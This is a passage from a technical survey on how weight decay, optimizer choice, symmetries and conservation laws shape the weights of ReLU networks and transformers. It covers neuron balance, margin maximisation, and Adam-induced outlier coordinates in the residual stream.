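If several solutions share the smallest norm, such as reordered copies of the same network, θ_λ may switch between them as λ shrinks, so the theorem guarantees convergence only along suitable sequences of λ. Each limit has the smallest norm among all weights that reach the lowest loss, including weights that compute different functions. Weight decay can therefore affect which function the network computes, as well as which weights represent that function.

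Martinet and Bungert consider losses that control both the values and the slopes of the function over a whole region of inputs. The comparison requires only a continuous loss and some weights that reach its minimum, so it also applies to a network of any depth trained on an ordinary dataset that it can fit perfectly.

With two hidden layers, such weights don't always exist. Martinet and Bungert construct a target function that networks with hidden layers of four and six neurons can approximate as closely as desired, in both values and slopes, but cannot compute exactly. Any sequence of weights whose loss approaches zero on this target grows without bound. The minimisers of the penalised loss therefore grow without bound as λ tends to zero, since they have no smallest-norm solution to approach.

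The theorem describes global minimisers, which training may not reach. The half-life of the imbalance is proportional to 1/λ, so if λ shrinks while the number of steps stays fixed, more of the initial imbalance remains. Training with very weak decay therefore has to last correspondingly longer to end near a smallest-norm solution.

### What decay leaves open

Weight decay removes some of the other freedom in a ReLU network's weights. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights don't affect the function, and setting them to zero gives the smallest norm. A neuron that is inactive on every training example receives no gradient from the training loss, so decay shrinks all its weights towards zero.

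Whether decay applies to biases matters for opposite pairs, whose boundaries can move without changing the function. For example, the function x can be written as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) or as ReLU(x − 5) − ReLU(5 − x) + 5. If decay applies to biases, the smallest sums of squares for these two forms are 4 and about 45.4, so decay favours the boundary at zero. But *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) describes leaving biases out of weight decay as common and good practice. Both forms then have the same minimum penalty, so decay doesn't favour either boundary. Decay also then equalises the norm of a unit's outgoing weights with the norm of its incoming weights, excluding the bias.

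Even if decay applies to every parameter, it doesn't determine how many copies of a neuron a network uses. The table shows three ways for two neurons to compute 6·ReLU(x).

| Weights (w, a) of the two neurons | Responses at x = 1 | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| (√6, √6) and (0, 0) | 2.45 and 0 | 12 |
| (2, 2) and (√2, √2) | 2 and 1.41 | 12 |
| (√3, √3) and (√3, √3) | 1.73 and 1.73 | 12 |

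The norm stays the same because the squared weights of a balanced neuron with product p add up to 2p, and the products in each row add up to 6. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) studies this freedom in ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases. If the network has no spare neurons and its function is identifiable, the smallest-norm weights are unique up to reordering. If there are spare neurons, each necessary neuron with weights (w, a) can split into copies (√c₁w, √c₁a), (√c₂w, √c₂a) and so on, where the shares c₁, c₂, … are non-negative and add up to 1. For the functions the paper considers, the smallest-norm weights can differ only by these splits and by reordering.

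Splitting neurons changes the responses of individual neurons but not the representational similarity matrix (RSM). Theiss and colleagues show that, under a feasibility condition, the RSM is unique at the smallest norm.

Rügamer tested the theory on data from a network with five inputs and five hidden neurons. He sampled weights for networks with 5 to 40 neurons from a probability distribution that favours good fits and small norms, rather than training to a single solution. According to the theory, when a neuron splits into two copies, each copy's share has a mean of one half and a standard deviation of about 0.19. The sampled shares closely followed the predicted distributions for groups of 2 to 14 copies.

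This confirms that the data and the penalty do not determine the shares, but not that a training algorithm would spread them in the same way. In the one-input example, suppose several neurons with positive incoming weights jointly learn 6·ReLU(x) from the input 1. As long as they stay active, each step with residual r multiplies every neuron's sum w + a by the same factor, 1 − η(r + λ). The ratios between these sums therefore never change, even with finite steps, noisy targets and weight decay.

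If two such neurons start at (0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2), they end near (1.10, 1.10) and (2.19, 2.19). Decay has balanced each neuron, but the second still has four times the share of the first because its initial weights were twice as large. The function and the training recipe alone don't determine this ratio. With several inputs, neurons usually start in different directions, so this calculation no longer applies.

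Weight decay leaves linear layers free to rotate the hidden activity, because rotations change neither layer's norm. In a linear network that copies two inputs to two outputs, the squared weights sum to 4 when the hidden activity is (x₁, x₂) or any rotation of it. They sum to 6 when it is (x₁ + x₂, x₂), so weight decay rules out that solution. In a linear network that copies 100 inputs through 100 hidden neurons, weight decay reduces the number of free dimensions from 10,000 to 4,950.

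### Groups of similar neurons

In experiments, weight decay seems to encourage copies of neurons, not just allow them. Ziyin trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured the correlations between the responses of neurons in the penultimate layer. The neurons formed blocks with highly correlated responses when weight decay was used, but such blocks were rare without it.

Ziyin explains this using permutation symmetry. Let θ_a and θ_b contain all the weights of two interchangeable neurons. Replacing both with their average reduces the sum of squared weights by ½‖θ_a − θ_b‖². This may make the fit worse, but by an amount that doesn't depend on the strength of the decay, so sufficiently strong decay makes the replacement lower the total loss. Once two neurons are identical, they receive identical gradients, so ordinary training can't separate them.

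The theorem doesn't imply that weak decay makes copies equal in size, because among weights that compute the same function, equal and unequal copies have the same norm. Averaging (2, 2) and (√2, √2) in the table above lowers the norm, but it also changes the function, lowering the output at x = 1 from 6 to 5.83. The experiment doesn't show that the neurons in a block were equal in size either, because correlations ignore scale. A neuron that always responds twice as strongly as another is perfectly correlated with it.

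Weak decay can still favor neurons that point in the same direction. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) and both inputs are positive in all the training data. A single neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂), gives the same outputs on these data. The smallest possible sum of squared weights is 4 for the two separate neurons but 2√2, about 2.83, for the single neuron or for any number of parallel neurons that together compute the same function. The two functions differ when one input is negative and the other is positive, so decay here selects between functions as well as between weights.

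A similar choice may have contributed to the blocks in ResNet-18, since the networks trained with and without decay may not have computed the same function. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) studies condensation, the gathering of neurons into a few directions, under gradient flow with decay on all parameters, starting from large random weights. Two neurons are enough to compute its main target function, 0.2·ReLU(x − 1/3) + 0.2·ReLU(−x − 1/3), so any wider network has spare neurons that can become copies.

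### When noise keeps neurons unbalanced

Gradient noise can prevent weight decay from balancing a neuron. In the notation used earlier for the noise equilibrium, noise changes the conserved quantity C = θᵀAθ by η²Tr(ΣA)/B per step on average, while decay changes it by about −2ηλC. Near a minimum of the loss, the two effects cancel when

2λC = ηTr(ΣA)/B.

Ziyin and colleagues write this as 4γC = σ²Tr(ΣA), where γ = λ/2, σ² = η/(2B), and C is half of θᵀAθ. They prove that each orbit still has one equilibrium when training includes decay. Stronger decay moves it towards balance, while larger steps and smaller batches move it towards the equilibrium set by noise alone.

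For the earlier linear neuron with 100 independent inputs, noise alone leads to ‖w‖² = 100a². With decay, if the inputs and the label errors have variance 1 and we write κ = η/(2λB), the equilibrium is at

‖w‖²/a² = (1 + 100κ)/(1 + κ).

For η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0005, the batch size makes a large difference:

| Examples per batch | ‖w‖²/a² at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50.5 |
| 100 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 |
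| 10,000 | 1.1 |

You can't conclude that a network's neurons are balanced just because it was trained with weight decay. You also need the step size, the batch size and an estimate of the gradient noise. Cutting the step size at the end of training moves the equilibrium towards balance, but it also slows the decay that would take the weights there.

### Layers with normalisation

If a normalisation layer makes the output independent of the size of a weight vector θ, shrinking θ lowers the penalty without changing the loss. The penalised loss therefore has no minimum, because it keeps falling as θ approaches 0, where the normalisation would divide by zero.

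SGD nevertheless keeps the norm away from zero, because every finite gradient step makes such a vector longer. The gradient also grows as θ shrinks: halving θ doubles the gradient. If the gradient has length G/‖θ‖, the formula of Kunin and colleagues becomes

d‖θ‖²/dt = −2λ‖θ‖² + ηG²/‖θ‖².

The shrinkage from weight decay cancels the growth from gradient steps when ‖θ‖⁴ = ηG²/(2λ). For η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and G = 1, the equilibrium norm is about 3.16. If G stays constant, the gap between ‖θ‖⁴ and its equilibrium value halves about every 3,500 steps. With infinitely small steps, the gradient would not increase the norm, and weight decay would shrink it towards zero.

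The norm doesn't affect the function, but it affects how quickly the function changes during training, because a step of a given length turns a shorter vector through a larger angle. At equilibrium, each step turns the vector by about √(2ηλ) radians, which is 0.01 radians (0.6 degrees) in the example. This angle doesn't depend on G, so layers with very different gradients turn at the same rate.

Kosson and colleagues extended this analysis to SGD with momentum and several other optimizers. They assumed that noise dominates the gradients, but the predicted angles also agreed closely with measurements from training a ResNet-50 image classifier and a small GPT-2 language model with extra weight normalisation. The final layer of ResNet-50, whose scale does affect the output, turned more slowly than predicted for normalised layers. Its gradient had an average component along the weights that partly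 counteracted the decay.

Lowering the step size lowers the equilibrium norm, but the weights can't shrink fast enough to keep up if the step size falls quickly. Kosson and colleagues observed this lag late in the training of a small image classifier with a decreasing step size. Its final norms were above the equilibrium values for the final step size, so inferring them would require the whole recent step-size schedule.

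## Does training without weight decay still favour small norms?

Without weight decay, the answer depends on whether the loss reaches its minimum at finite weights. In regression it usually does, so the weights stop growing and any initial imbalance remains. In classification the loss can keep falling as long as the weights grow, and as they grow, a fixed imbalance becomes smaller relative to them.

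A network f can sort inputs into two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, by the sign of its output. The margin of a training example (x, y) is q = y·f(x), which is positive if the network classifies the example correctly. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−q)), and theorists often replace it with the simpler exponential loss e^(−q). Both losses fall as the margin rises but never reach zero.

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks with no biases after the first layer are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers. Once such a network classifies every example correctly, scaling up all its weights lowers the loss without changing any predicted class. Weights of different sizes can be compared by their normalised margin, which is the smallest margin in the dataset divided by ‖θ‖^L.

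Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, relate this growth to a problem about small norms:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to qₙ ≥ 1 for every training example n.

The solutions have the largest possible normalised margin. Every solution is a KKT point, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, which means that it satisfies the constraints and

θ = Σₙ λₙ∇qₙ(θ), with λₙ ≥ 0, and λₙ = 0 unless qₙ = 1.

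A KKT point is the constrained version of a point with zero gradient. It need not solve the constrained problem, just as a point with zero gradient need not be a minimum.

Lyu and Li's theorem covers gradient flow on homogeneous networks if the loss ever falls low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly. The loss then tends to zero and the norm tends to infinity. They proved that every limit point of the direction θ/‖θ‖ is the direction of a KKT point, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that the direction converges. For gradient descent with finite steps, Lyu and Li's proof requires a smooth network, which excludes ReLU networks.

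The exponential loss gives a simple way to see where the KKT equation comes from. Under this loss, gradient flow moves the weights with velocity Σₙ e^(−qₙ)∇qₙ. As the margins grow, the examples with the smallest margins dominate this sum. If the weights grow without limit while settling into a fixed direction, their velocity must eventually point in that direction too. The weights are then proportional to a non-negative combination of the margin gradients of the smallest-margin examples, as the KKT equation requires. The full proof uses a smoothed version of the normalised margin, which never decreases, and which increases whenever the direction changes. Because it can't increase without limit, the direction must eventually come close to meeting the KKT conditions.

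### Why the imbalance fades

Let w and a be a hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and θ all the weights in the network. Gradient flow keeps each neuron's imbalance ‖w‖² − ‖a‖² constant while ‖θ‖² grows without limit, so the imbalance divided by ‖θ‖² tends to zero. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) uses this to prove that in the limit direction of a two-layer network, every hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing norms are equal.

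The KKT equation gives the same result. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change any margin, so w·∂qₙ/∂w = a·∂qₙ/∂a for every example. Taking the inner product of the equation for w with w, and of the equation for a with a, then gives ‖w‖² = ‖a‖².

The table shows gradient flow in the one-neuron network a·ReLU(wx), trained with the exponential loss on the single input 1 with label 1. The weights start at (2, 0.1), and gradient flow keeps their imbalance at its initial value of 3.99.

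| Output at x = 1 | Training time | Weights (w, a) | w/a | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | (2, 0.1) | 20 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 17 | (2.72, 1.84) | 1.48 | 0.464 |
| 10 | 1,200 | (3.49, 2.86) | 1.22 | 0.490 |
| 20 | 13 million | (4.70, 4.25) | 1.10 | 0.498 |
| 40 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | (6.48, 6.17) | 1.05 | 0.499 |

The normalised margin is at most 0.5, the value it would have if the neuron were balanced. Most of the difference between w and a disappears in the first 17 units of time. After that, halving the remaining percentage gap between them takes more than the square of the time already spent, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the output grows.

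The imbalance relative to ‖θ‖² shrinks even more slowly in deeper networks. Lyu and Li prove that the norm grows in proportion to (log t)^(1/L), so this ratio shrinks like (log t)^(−2/L). In a network with ten layers, halving the ratio requires multiplying log t by about 32, which means raising the training time to the 32nd power.

Lyu and Li also trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. With a constant step size of 0.01, the normalised margin reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data and was still rising. When they raised the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of passes, and the training loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. They measured margins, not the balance of individual neurons. Few people train a network for nearly this long.

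The initial weights can have a lasting effect even when the limit doesn't depend on them. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study the network ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂), trained to give a negative output at −1 and a positive output at 1. The best boundary between the classes is at 0, as far as possible from both examples. Once each neuron responds to only one of the examples, the boundary lies at

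(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches a constant set by the initial weights, and the denominator grows like ln t. The distance from the best boundary therefore shrinks only like 1/ln t for almost all starting weights that classify both examples correctly. In simulations with a standard initialisation rule, 2,368 of 10,000 runs reached a low loss. In more than 10% of those runs, the numerator approached a value of at least 1, so bringing the boundary within 0.01 of the best position would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps. The constant's effect fades for the same reason as the effect of an imbalance between layers, although the constant isn't itself such an imbalance, because this network's outgoing weights are fixed.

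### When the limit does not have the smallest norm

Vardi and colleagues show that the KKT point reached by gradient flow may not even be a local optimum of the margin problem. Their example has two ReLU neurons without biases and two inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label 1. If the first neuron starts with a positive outgoing weight and is active on both inputs, while the second is active on neither, the second never receives a gradient and the first must fit both inputs alone.

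The first neuron's incoming weights turn towards (0, 1), which is 76 degrees away from each input. Scaled to a margin of 1, the limit has incoming weights (0, 2) and outgoing weight 2 for the first neuron, and zeros for the second. Its sum of squared weights is 8. Using one neuron for each input would achieve the same margin with a sum of about 3.9. Some weights arbitrarily close to the limit also achieve this margin with a sum below 8. To find them, we can shrink the first neuron's weights slightly, tilt its incoming weights towards one input, and use the second neuron to make up the shortfall on the other.

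With random Gaussian weights, about 0.6% of runs start with one of the two neurons active on both inputs with a positive outgoing weight, and the other inactive on both. This failure is therefore rare, but it doesn't require a finely tuned start, and it still occurs if the inputs change slightly. If the angle between the inputs is close enough to 180 degrees, the norm at the limit can exceed the smallest possible norm by any factor.

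Vardi and colleagues prove better guarantees for some other architectures. Fully connected linear networks of any depth reach a global optimum. Two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights reach a local optimum if, in the limit, no hidden neuron receives an input of exactly zero on any training example. The guarantee fails for convolutional networks, which share weights.

In the two-neuron example, training fails to find the best function, but the limit computes its own function, 4·ReLU(x₂), with the smallest possible norm. The second neuron's weights are zero in the limit only because the first neuron's weights grow forever. The second neuron's actual weights keep their initial values, including any imbalance, and it still responds to new inputs such as (0, −1). We therefore can't infer anything about the scale of a neuron that has stopped growing from the fact that its relative imbalance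 vanishes.

Balance is also a weaker property than having the smallest norm in the fiber. A network can compute 3·ReLU(x) as 4·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with both neurons balanced. Its squared weights sum to 10, while a single balanced neuron computes the same function with a sum of 6. The KKT equation rules out this kind of cancellation. It requires w = a·g, with the same vector g for all neurons active on the same examples, so if two such neurons have outgoing weights of opposite sign, their input weights must point in opposite directions.

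However, like weight decay, the KKT equation does not determine how the combined output is divided among neurons that point in the same direction. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, describe this freedom for a classifier that they expect training from a small initialisation to find when each class consists of several clusters.

In one setting, the initial weights determine how much each hidden neuron contributes to the output. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies networks with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. A linear classifier can separate the data, and for every input x the data also contain −x with the opposite label. From small enough random weights, gradient flow reaches the largest possible normalised margin with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)), where m is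 the number of hidden neurons.

While the weights are still tiny, the neurons form two groups that point in opposite directions. In the limit of vanishing initial weights, each group then behaves like a single neuron divided among its members in fixed proportions. The random initial weights set these proportions, even when training maximises the margin. However, Lyu and colleagues show that adding only three suitable examples to any linearly separable dataset can make the same training end with a suboptimal margin.

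### Regression keeps the imbalance

With the squared loss, the gradient is zero once the network fits its targets, so the weights stop changing and the norm stays finite. In the one-neuron example with target 6, gradient flow from (2, 0.1) stops at (2.88, 2.08), where w is 39% larger than a. The classification run in the table passes through the same point, but its weights keep growing.

Classification behaves like regression in this respect if the data aren't separable. Suppose the input 1 has label 1 in three quarters of the examples and label −1 in the rest. The logistic loss is then smallest when the output is ln 3, about 1.10. Gradient flow from (2, 0.1) converges to about (2.07, 0.53), where the weights are still far from balanced.

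Small initial weights make the imbalance small in regression, but they don't ensure that training finds the function with the smallest norm. For training inputs at right angles to one another, Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion proved that gradient flow from small initial weights finds this function if at least one neuron with a positive outgoing weight starts active on all the examples with positive targets, and at least one with a negative outgoing weight starts active on all the examples with negative targets. Random initial weights typically meet this condition only if the number of neurons is exponential in the number of examples.

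*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* analyses training with fewer neurons. As the initial weights tend to zero, training becomes a series of long pauses and sudden jumps. At each jump, one neuron grows from almost nothing and fits all the remaining examples of the right sign on which it started active, about half of those with that sign. The norm ends up larger than necessary because splitting the examples between neurons increases it. A balanced neuron that fits k examples with target 1 has squared weights summing to 2√k, so the total is 4 for one neuron fitting four examples, but about 5.7 for two neurons fitting two each.

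If each neuron fits exactly half of what remains, the total is about 2.4 times the minimum. The paper proves that when all targets are 1 or −1, the total is at most five times the minimum, with high probability for large datasets and networks that aren't too wide. The number of neurons must still grow at least logarithmically with the number of examples, or the network may not fit the data.

For more general data, *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) characterises the solution for networks with one or two neurons and high-dimensional inputs. It reports that these networks differ fundamentally from linear regression in that the data determine which examples a neuron responds to.

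### Student neurons that share a teacher

Zhu, Liu and Cevher (2025), in *How Gradient Descent Balances Features*, prove a stronger preference for small norms in a regression problem where the target is a sum of k ReLU neurons, called teachers. The network being trained has m ≥ k ReLU neurons, called students. All outgoing weights are fixed at 1. Gradient descent starts from small random weights and uses a small step size to minimise the expected squared error over Gaussian inputs.

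Training goes through three phases. Each student first turns towards one teacher, then the students aligned with each teacher grow until their combined length matches the teacher's, and finally the remaining error shrinks towards zero. In the last phase, the loss after T steps is at most proportional to 1/T³. Simulations with 100 inputs, two or four teachers and 12 to 40 students agreed with this rate.

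The norms of the students in a group also become similar. If a teacher of norm ‖v‖ has r students, each ends with a norm between ‖v‖/(4r) and 4‖v‖/r. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a bias towards the minimum "balanced" norm, where "balanced" means that students with the same teacher have similar norms, not that a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have similar norms. If two students share a teacher of norm 6, their squared norms sum to 18 when their norms are 3 and 3, but to 26 when they are 1 and 5. The theorem's bounds allow both cases, so the theorem establishes rough balance but not the exact minimum.

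The result from Zhu and colleagues also relies on strong assumptions. The teachers must be at right angles to one another and equally long, and each must attract a similar number of students. Each student must start clearly closer to one teacher and nearly at right angles to all the others. Zhu and colleagues assume this starting condition rather than derive it from random initial weights.

Fixing the outgoing weights also affects how neurons share the function. Suppose two neurons with incoming weights 0.1 and 0.2 jointly learn 6·ReLU(x) from the input 1. If their outgoing weights are fixed at 1, both incoming weights receive the same gradient, so they grow equally, to 2.95 and 3.05. In the earlier weight-decay example, where the outgoing weights could also change, the neuron that started twice as large kept a share four times as large as the other's.

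## What changes with Adam and with transformers?

Nearly all the results so far concern fully connected or convolutional networks and plain gradient steps. Today's language models are transformers, usually trained with Adam or AdamW. Transformers have more symmetries than ReLU networks, and Adam breaks the conservation laws that fix a neuron's scale under gradient flow.

A transformer represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). An attention head moves information between tokens using four weight matrices. The query matrix Q and the key matrix K turn each token's vector into a shorter query and a shorter key, and the inner product of one token's query with another token's key is a score. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The value matrix V shortens the token vectors, the head averages the results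 using these numbers, and the output matrix O expands the average to full length. If the rows of X are the token vectors, the head computes, up to a constant factor in the scores,

softmax(XQᵀKXᵀ)XVᵀO.

Q and K affect the output only through the product QᵀK, and V and O only through VᵀO. Replacing Q with GQ and K with (G⁻¹)ᵀK therefore leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix G. Zhao and colleagues list this among the standard symmetries of transformers. Kim's rescaling of attention heads is the special case in which G multiplies everything by one number. If the queries and keys have 64 coordinates, G contains 4,096 free numbers, and V and O allow another 4,096.

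Models with rotary position encoding, such as the Llama family, allow less freedom between Q and K. They rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on the token's position, so G must commute with these rotations. With 64 coordinates, G has 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. The freedom between V and O is unchanged.

### The laws of an attention head

The product QᵀK has the same form as W₂W₁ in a linear network, with K as the first layer and Qᵀ as the second. The matrix law for linear layers therefore applies, so gradient flow keeps QQᵀ − KKᵀ constant. It keeps VVᵀ − OOᵀ constant for the same reason.

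Marcotte and colleagues prove that a single head has no other conservation laws except functions of these two matrices. The proof assumes inputs of at least three tokens, weight matrices meeting certain rank conditions, and a loss whose derivatives can point in any direction in the space of outputs. In a layer with several heads, each head obeys both laws, but Marcotte and colleagues leave open whether the layer has any others.

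Some models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several query matrices share one key matrix and one value matrix. If the shared key matrix changes, every query matrix in the group needs the same compensating change to keep the network's function the same. The conserved quantity is the sum of QQᵀ over the group minus KKᵀ. Nguyen and Montúfar track the laws for both kinds of attention in a six-layer language model trained with SGD. They also track sums of the same matrices, which gradient flow does not conserve. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) reports that the errors in such laws stayed bounded across several architectures and datasets.

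Under gradient flow, weight decay drives both conserved matrices to zero, as it does in linear layers. For a given product QᵀK, the sum of squared weights is smallest exactly when QQᵀ = KKᵀ. This condition still allows the internal coordinates of Q and K to rotate together.

For example, suppose a head with two internal coordinates has

QᵀK = diag(4, 1),

the matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Setting Q = diag(4, 1) and K = diag(1, 1) gives a sum of squares of 19. The minimum is 10, which Q = K = diag(2, 1) achieves. The first coordinate of each query is then 2x₁. After rotating both matrices by 45 degrees, the sum is still 10 and every score is the same, but the first coordinate of each query is now about 1.41x₁ − 0.71x₂. Someone who knew the function and the norm could work out the scores but not what a single query coordinate responds to. With 64 coordinates and no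 rotary encoding, balance leaves 2,016 free dimensions in Q and K. If the initial weights are Gaussian, gradient flow makes all these rotations equally likely, as it does in linear layers.

### Laws across residual connections

Each block of a transformer adds its output to its input, so it computes x + g(θ, x), where g is an attention layer or a small fully connected network. Because x doesn't depend on the block's weights θ, adding it doesn't change the derivatives with respect to θ. Training can therefore move θ in the same directions with or without the added x, so the block has the same conservation laws either way. Marcotte and colleagues prove that, inside a deep network, the laws that involve only one block's weights are the laws of that block on its own. The transformer they study has one head per attention layer and no normalisation.

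The last matrix of one block and the first matrix of the next behave differently. Suppose the first block adds uh to its input x and the next block multiplies the result by v. The next block then receives

v(x + uh) = vx + vuh.

With u = 3 and v = 2, v(x + uh) equals 2x + 6h. Doubling u and halving v gives x + 6h, a different function. Without the residual connection, both settings would give 6h. Marcotte and colleagues prove that, for residual networks, the only conserved quantities computed from these two matrices alone are constants.

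A conservation law could still involve weights from more than one block. Numerical checks on networks with two residual blocks found no such extra laws when the input had more than one dimension, but there can be some when the input is one-dimensional. One example is a network whose first block adds u·ReLU(vx) to its input x and whose second block has the same form with weights s and t. When u, v and t have the same sign, every dataset pushes the four weights along a single line. Gradient flow then conserves three quantities, one more than the two blocks account for on their own.

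A complete language model also has an embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and an unembedding matrix, which turns the final vectors into predictions. Including them restores a symmetry of the residual stream, the running sum that passes through all the blocks. In a model without normalisation, we can multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by an invertible matrix G, and every matrix that reads from it by G⁻¹, without changing the function. Nguyen and Montúfar's criterion then gives a conservation law that links all the blocks: the sum of WWᵀ over the writing matrices minus the sum of WᵀW over the reading matrices stays constant. Normalisation that rescales each vector to a standard length allows only rotations of the stream, and rotations give no conservation law.

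### Steps that depend on the coordinates

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and changes the weight by −ηm/√v. (A small constant ε in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If the averages include only the current step, m is the current gradient g and √v is |g|, so the step is −η·sign(g). This simplified method, called sign descent, moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by the same amount.

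Sign descent gives different results in different coordinates. Suppose two weights have the gradient (2, 1). Gradient descent moves them along −(2, 1), while sign descent moves them along −(1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes about (0.71, 2.12), and sign descent again moves along −(1, 1). In the original coordinates, that step points along −(1, 0), whereas the gradient descent step would still point along −(2, 1). Sign descent does commute with reordering the coordinates or reversing their signs, so Adam still treats the neurons in a layer alike.

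In the one-neuron example, sign descent increases w and a at the same rate while both are positive and the output is too low, so it preserves w − a instead of w² − a². Starting from (2, 0.1) with target wa = 6, sign descent ends at about (3.58, 1.68), whereas gradient flow ends at (2.88, 2.08). Sign descent therefore makes the final weights less balanced in this case, raising the imbalance w² − a² from 3.99 to about 10.

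Marcotte and colleagues computed the directions in which data can push the weights of two-layer linear networks and attention layers under the sign flow. They found no conservation laws except in the network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output, which conserves |w| − |a|. This is a numerical finding, but a linear neuron with two inputs shows why the laws disappear. Its incoming weights are (1, 1), its outgoing weight is 1, and every target is well above the current output. The table shows how fast each weight changes when the flow trains on one example.

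| Input | First incoming weight | Second incoming weight | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| (−0.5, 1) | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| (1, 1) | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Training on the first example for 0.1 units of time and then on the second for another 0.1 raises the outgoing weight to 1.2 and returns the incoming weights to (1, 1). The scale of one layer can therefore change while the other layer stays the same. The three rows are independent directions in a space of three weights, so no quantity can stay constant for every dataset.

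Without a conservation law, the initial weights and the function the network computes no longer determine a neuron's scale. We may still be able to predict the scale, but only by using the data and the path that training took. The calculation leaves out ordinary Adam's memory of past gradients and its random batches, so we can't use it to estimate how far a real run drifts from its initial imbalance.

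### Special coordinates in the residual stream

In trained language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values many times larger than the rest. This is surprising because the architecture allows any rotation of the stream, so we would expect a feature to point in an arbitrary direction and spread over many coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigated why this happens, using a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates took values beyond ±6 at some point in a test batch.

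One measure of the effect is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of a vector look like draws from a Gaussian distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The model's activations had a far higher kurtosis, and randomly rotating them brought it down to almost exactly 3.

Layer normalisation was one possible cause of the large values, because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own scale. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that treats all rotations alike, and the large values remained. Rounding error was another possible cause, because it depends on the coordinates in which a computer stores the numbers. But rotating the trained model's weights changed its loss by less than the variation between training runs with different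 random seeds.

They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. When all layers shared one rotation, the stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but rotating the activations back into the layers' coordinates restored the heavy tails. When each point where a layer read from or wrote to the stream had its own rotation, the tails were only slightly heavy. Both models performed as well as the original. Large values therefore appeared in the coordinates in which the layers stored their weights, and only when many layers shared those coordinates. Adam rescales gradients in the same coordinates, so Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed it, but they did not train a model with another optimizer.

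*Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream* (Caples and Neuhaus, 2024) compares two training runs of a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, one with Adam and one with SGD with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. The SGD model reached the same loss but needed about 16 times as many steps, so neither worse learning nor shorter training can explain its lack of outliers.

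In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and about 3 with SGD in a GPT-2 model, although their SGD model also predicted text less well. RMSProp, which keeps only the average of squared gradients, gave 70. They then built OrthoAdam, which computes Adam's averages in randomly rotated coordinates. It removed the outliers without reducing performance. This is stronger evidence than the SGD comparison, because OrthoAdam keeps Adam's adaptive steps and changes only the coordinates in which it computes them.

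The architecture also affects the outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) compares AdamW with SOAP, which runs AdamW in rotated coordinates that it learns during training. It uses a version of kurtosis that equals 1 when all coordinates are equally strong on average. In models with 125 million parameters, it reports:

| Transformer block | AdamW | SOAP |
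|---|---|---|
| Standard, with normalisation before each layer | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| With a gate on the attention output | 28.8 | 16.7 |
| Without standard normalisation layers | 12.0 | 1.2 |

At 7 billion parameters, this measure stayed below 10 in the block without standard normalisation, even with AdamW, but exceeded 600 in the standard block. So Adam favours certain coordinates, but whether this produces extreme values depends on the rest of the model.

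The large values depend on which of the equivalent sets of weights a model has, not on the function they compute. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the residual stream of trained language models, which removes the outliers without changing the output. This makes it easier to store the numbers with only 4 bits each. *S2D* (2026) treats the extreme magnitudes mainly as a side effect of AdamW, but argues that the directions involved carry meaning.

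Adam could therefore make weights easier to infer, despite having fewer conservation laws. If SGD starts from Gaussian weights in a model that treats all rotations of the stream alike, every rotation of the result is equally likely. Adam can make some rotations more likely than others, except when they differ only in the order or signs of the coordinates. But the outliers in Elhage and colleagues' model involved at most about 5% of the coordinates in a typical layer, and we can't tell from a high kurtosis whether training also determines the orientation of the others.

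### What AdamW's weight decay limits

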